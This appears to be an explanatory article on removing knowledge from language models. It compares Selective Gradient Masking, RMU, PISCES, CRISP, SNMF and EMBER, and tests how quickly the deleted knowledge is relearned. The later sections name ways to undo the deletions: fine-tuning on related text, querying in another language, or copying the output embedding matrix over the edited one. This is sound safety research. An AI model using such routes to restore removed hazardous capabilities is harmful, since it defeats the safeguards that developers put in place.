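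Some loss in related subjects is unavoidable, because knowing biology helps a model predict medical text. The weak filter's 7 per cent loss is a rough estimate of how much. Masking caused a much larger loss, but it left the model with as much biology as an ordinary model would learn from 1 per cent of the compute, compared with 5 per cent for the weak filter. That fivefold reduction might justify the extra loss for a dangerous subject, but it doesn't seem to for one that developers would merely prefer to avoid.

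The biology score was also low partly because the model had learned little biology in the first place. Its shortfall in biology was 85 per cent even before deletion, because biology articles could update so few parameters. Shilov and colleagues tried a looser version with 256 removable neurons, in which biology articles could also update the embeddings (the vectors a model looks up for each token) and some of the output weights. The shortfall was then 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent afterwards. With this version, a developer could release the model without biology and give a trusted hospital the complete model, which would not need to be retaught.

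### How quickly biology came back

To test relearning, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all of the model's parameters on an even mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did. One method they tested was RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes a finished model so that its activations on the unwanted topic move towards random vectors.

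| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

RMU evidently left most of the knowledge in place, but the masked model took as long to learn biology as a model that had never read a biology article. The Wikipedia data contain about 137 million tokens of biology, and recovery required about two-thirds of that amount.

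This is good for security. The hospital's staff would have to teach the model biology from the beginning, but the deletion would not have made the subject any harder to learn.

The masked model also started with slightly worse general knowledge, which might have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the masked model's. The masked model recovered in about as many steps as the weakly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first. The researchers infer that the method erased some of the biology knowledge only superficially. It seems that most of the knowledge was removed or never formed, and a smaller part was hidden.

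### Deleting a concept from a finished model

Masking requires developers to choose the topic before training, so it doesn't help with a model they already have. In 2024, Lo, Cohen and Barez gave an early warning about deleting concepts after training. They found that models pruned to remove a concept could relearn it very quickly, according to a summary by Cloud and colleagues, who suggest this may be because it is so hard to find exactly which parts of a trained network hold a concept.

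PISCES, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues introduced in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), is designed to be more exact. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features for the concept, then edits the weights of the model's MLPs (the blocks of neurons in each layer) along those features, without fine-tuning. Suslik, Shafran and Geva tested it on eight concepts, including baseball and uranium, in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026). After the edits, Llama-3.1-8B could still recognise many answers that it no longer produced. Its accuracy on questions about the deleted concept fell from 74.5 to 5.3 per cent when it had to write its own answers, but only from 86.2 to 51.5 per cent when it could choose from four options, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

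The edit also damaged knowledge of related subjects. Accuracy on written questions about them fell from 78.5 to 40.0 per cent, and a score for coherence and following instructions fell from 1.96 to 1.66. Settings chosen for written answers kept accuracy on related subjects at 65.0 per cent and the coherence score at about 1.9, but the model still correctly answered 76.0 per cent of the multiple-choice questions about the deleted concept.

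Suslik and colleagues argue that such methods fail partly because they overlook the embeddings. Their own method, EMBER, writes the embedding of each token $t$ as a sum of shared features $z_i$ plus a remainder, picks out the features that belong to the concept, and subtracts them:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in \text{concept}} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

Here $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of feature $i$ in the token's embedding. A strength of $\delta = 1$ subtracts exactly that amount, but Suslik and colleagues tried values up to 200, which subtract far more. They designed EMBER to accompany a method that edits the MLPs.

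For the relearning test, they fine-tuned each edited model for two passes on paragraphs about the deleted concept. They made sure the paragraphs did not contain the answers to the test questions, so any answers that returned probably came from knowledge still in the model. The next table gives results for Llama, averaged over 18 concepts. CRISP fine-tunes a model to suppress the concept's sparse-autoencoder features, and SNMF edits the MLPs along features found by a matrix factorisation. The share regained is the rise in accuracy during relearning divided by the fall that deletion caused.

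| Method | After deletion | After relearning | Share regained | Related subjects, written answers | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | – | – | 79.3% | 1.96 |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 77% | 44.9% | 1.95 |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 82% | 43.4% | 1.92 |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 40% | 56.4% | 1.90 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 44% | 56.0% | 1.91 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 11% | 56.1% | 1.92 |

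The paper's headline figure of 35 per cent comes from combining SNMF with EMBER. Adding EMBER to the older methods limited recovery to 47 and 52 per cent, still a large improvement. The benefit was smaller on Gemma-2-2B, where EMBER reduced accuracy after relearning from 56 to 47 per cent for RMU and from 55 to 42 per cent for CRISP.

Adding EMBER to RMU or CRISP also preserved more related knowledge than using either method alone, presumably because the RMU or CRISP edit could then be gentler. But with SNMF and EMBER, Llama's accuracy on written questions about related subjects was still 23 points lower than before deletion, and its MMLU score fell from 65.0 to 60.4.

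The average coherence score barely changed, but there was some local damage. EMBER changed at most 174 of Llama's token embeddings per concept, and few test prompts contain those tokens. After SNMF and EMBER deleted Valentine's Day, Llama could describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film. Methods that leave the embeddings alone caused similar problems. After CRISP deleted gambling, Llama gave a garbled answer to a question about the blackjack oak, a tree. A company would have good reason to worry about this damage if it wanted to fine-tune the first model to recommend films.

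### Gone, hidden or rebuilt elsewhere?

RMU and CRISP mostly hid the concept. Llama regained about four-fifths of the lost accuracy from paragraphs that did not contain the answers, so it must have kept most of what it needed to answer correctly.

A low score after relearning in this test is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Suslik and colleagues also ran EMBER alone, which changes some embeddings but none of the model's layers, on five of the concepts. Llama's accuracy was 40.8 per cent after the edit and only 52.6 per cent after relearning. The facts stored in the layers were presumably all still there, yet fine-tuning did not bring most of them back.

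EMBER on its own looks more like association editing than concept removal, since it changes what the model associates with a word such as "Hogwarts". Suslik and colleagues acknowledge two ways around it. EMBER edits only English tokens, so a question in another language might still elicit the concept. Also, a model such as Gemma originally uses the same matrix to read and write tokens, and EMBER edits only the input copy, so an attacker could undo the edit by copying the output matrix over it.

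But the edit does more than make a few words unreadable. When Suslik and colleagues replaced the same embeddings with the average embedding, Llama still answered 69.6 per cent of questions across all 18 concepts, compared with 45.8 per cent after EMBER. Subtracting a feature many times over may give a word a misleading meaning, which could interfere with recall more than the average embedding does.

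The evidence that a concept is gone is stronger for Selective Gradient Masking, because Shilov and colleagues compared relearning with first-time learning. Deletion zeroes all the weights into and out of the removable neurons and attention heads, so those weights then receive no gradient, as with the deleted red axis. Unless the fine-tuning run gave them new starting values, the model must have relearned biology in its remaining parameters, and developers could not then delete it again in the same way.

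For methods that edit a finished model, developers could test how the model relearned the knowledge by applying the original edit again. If the knowledge disappears, training probably restored the old route to it. If it survives, training probably built another.

### Learning an unrelated task after deletion

All these relearning tests train the model on the deleted topic. Neither Shilov and colleagues nor Suslik and colleagues report teaching an edited model an unrelated new task, so their results cannot show whether deletion reduces plasticity more broadly. The closest evidence is still from Rosati and colleagues, whose defended model learned to turn tables into sentences as well as an undefended one did, but their method did not delete any parameters.

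I suspect a masked model would learn a subject distant from the deleted concept, such as tax law, almost normally. Deletion disables about 3 per cent of the model's attention heads and under 2 per cent of its neurons, and the rest of the model has already been trained to work without them.

Pharmacology would be a harder case, because the masked model starts with less of the chemistry and medicine that the subject builds on. It would probably need more training, but that alone would not show that it had become worse at learning. A fair test would stop training a filtered model when it predicts pharmacology as well as the masked model does, then give both the same further training. If they improved at the same rate, the deletion would have removed only knowledge, which more text could supply. If the masked model improved more slowly, the deletion would have damaged its ability to learn.
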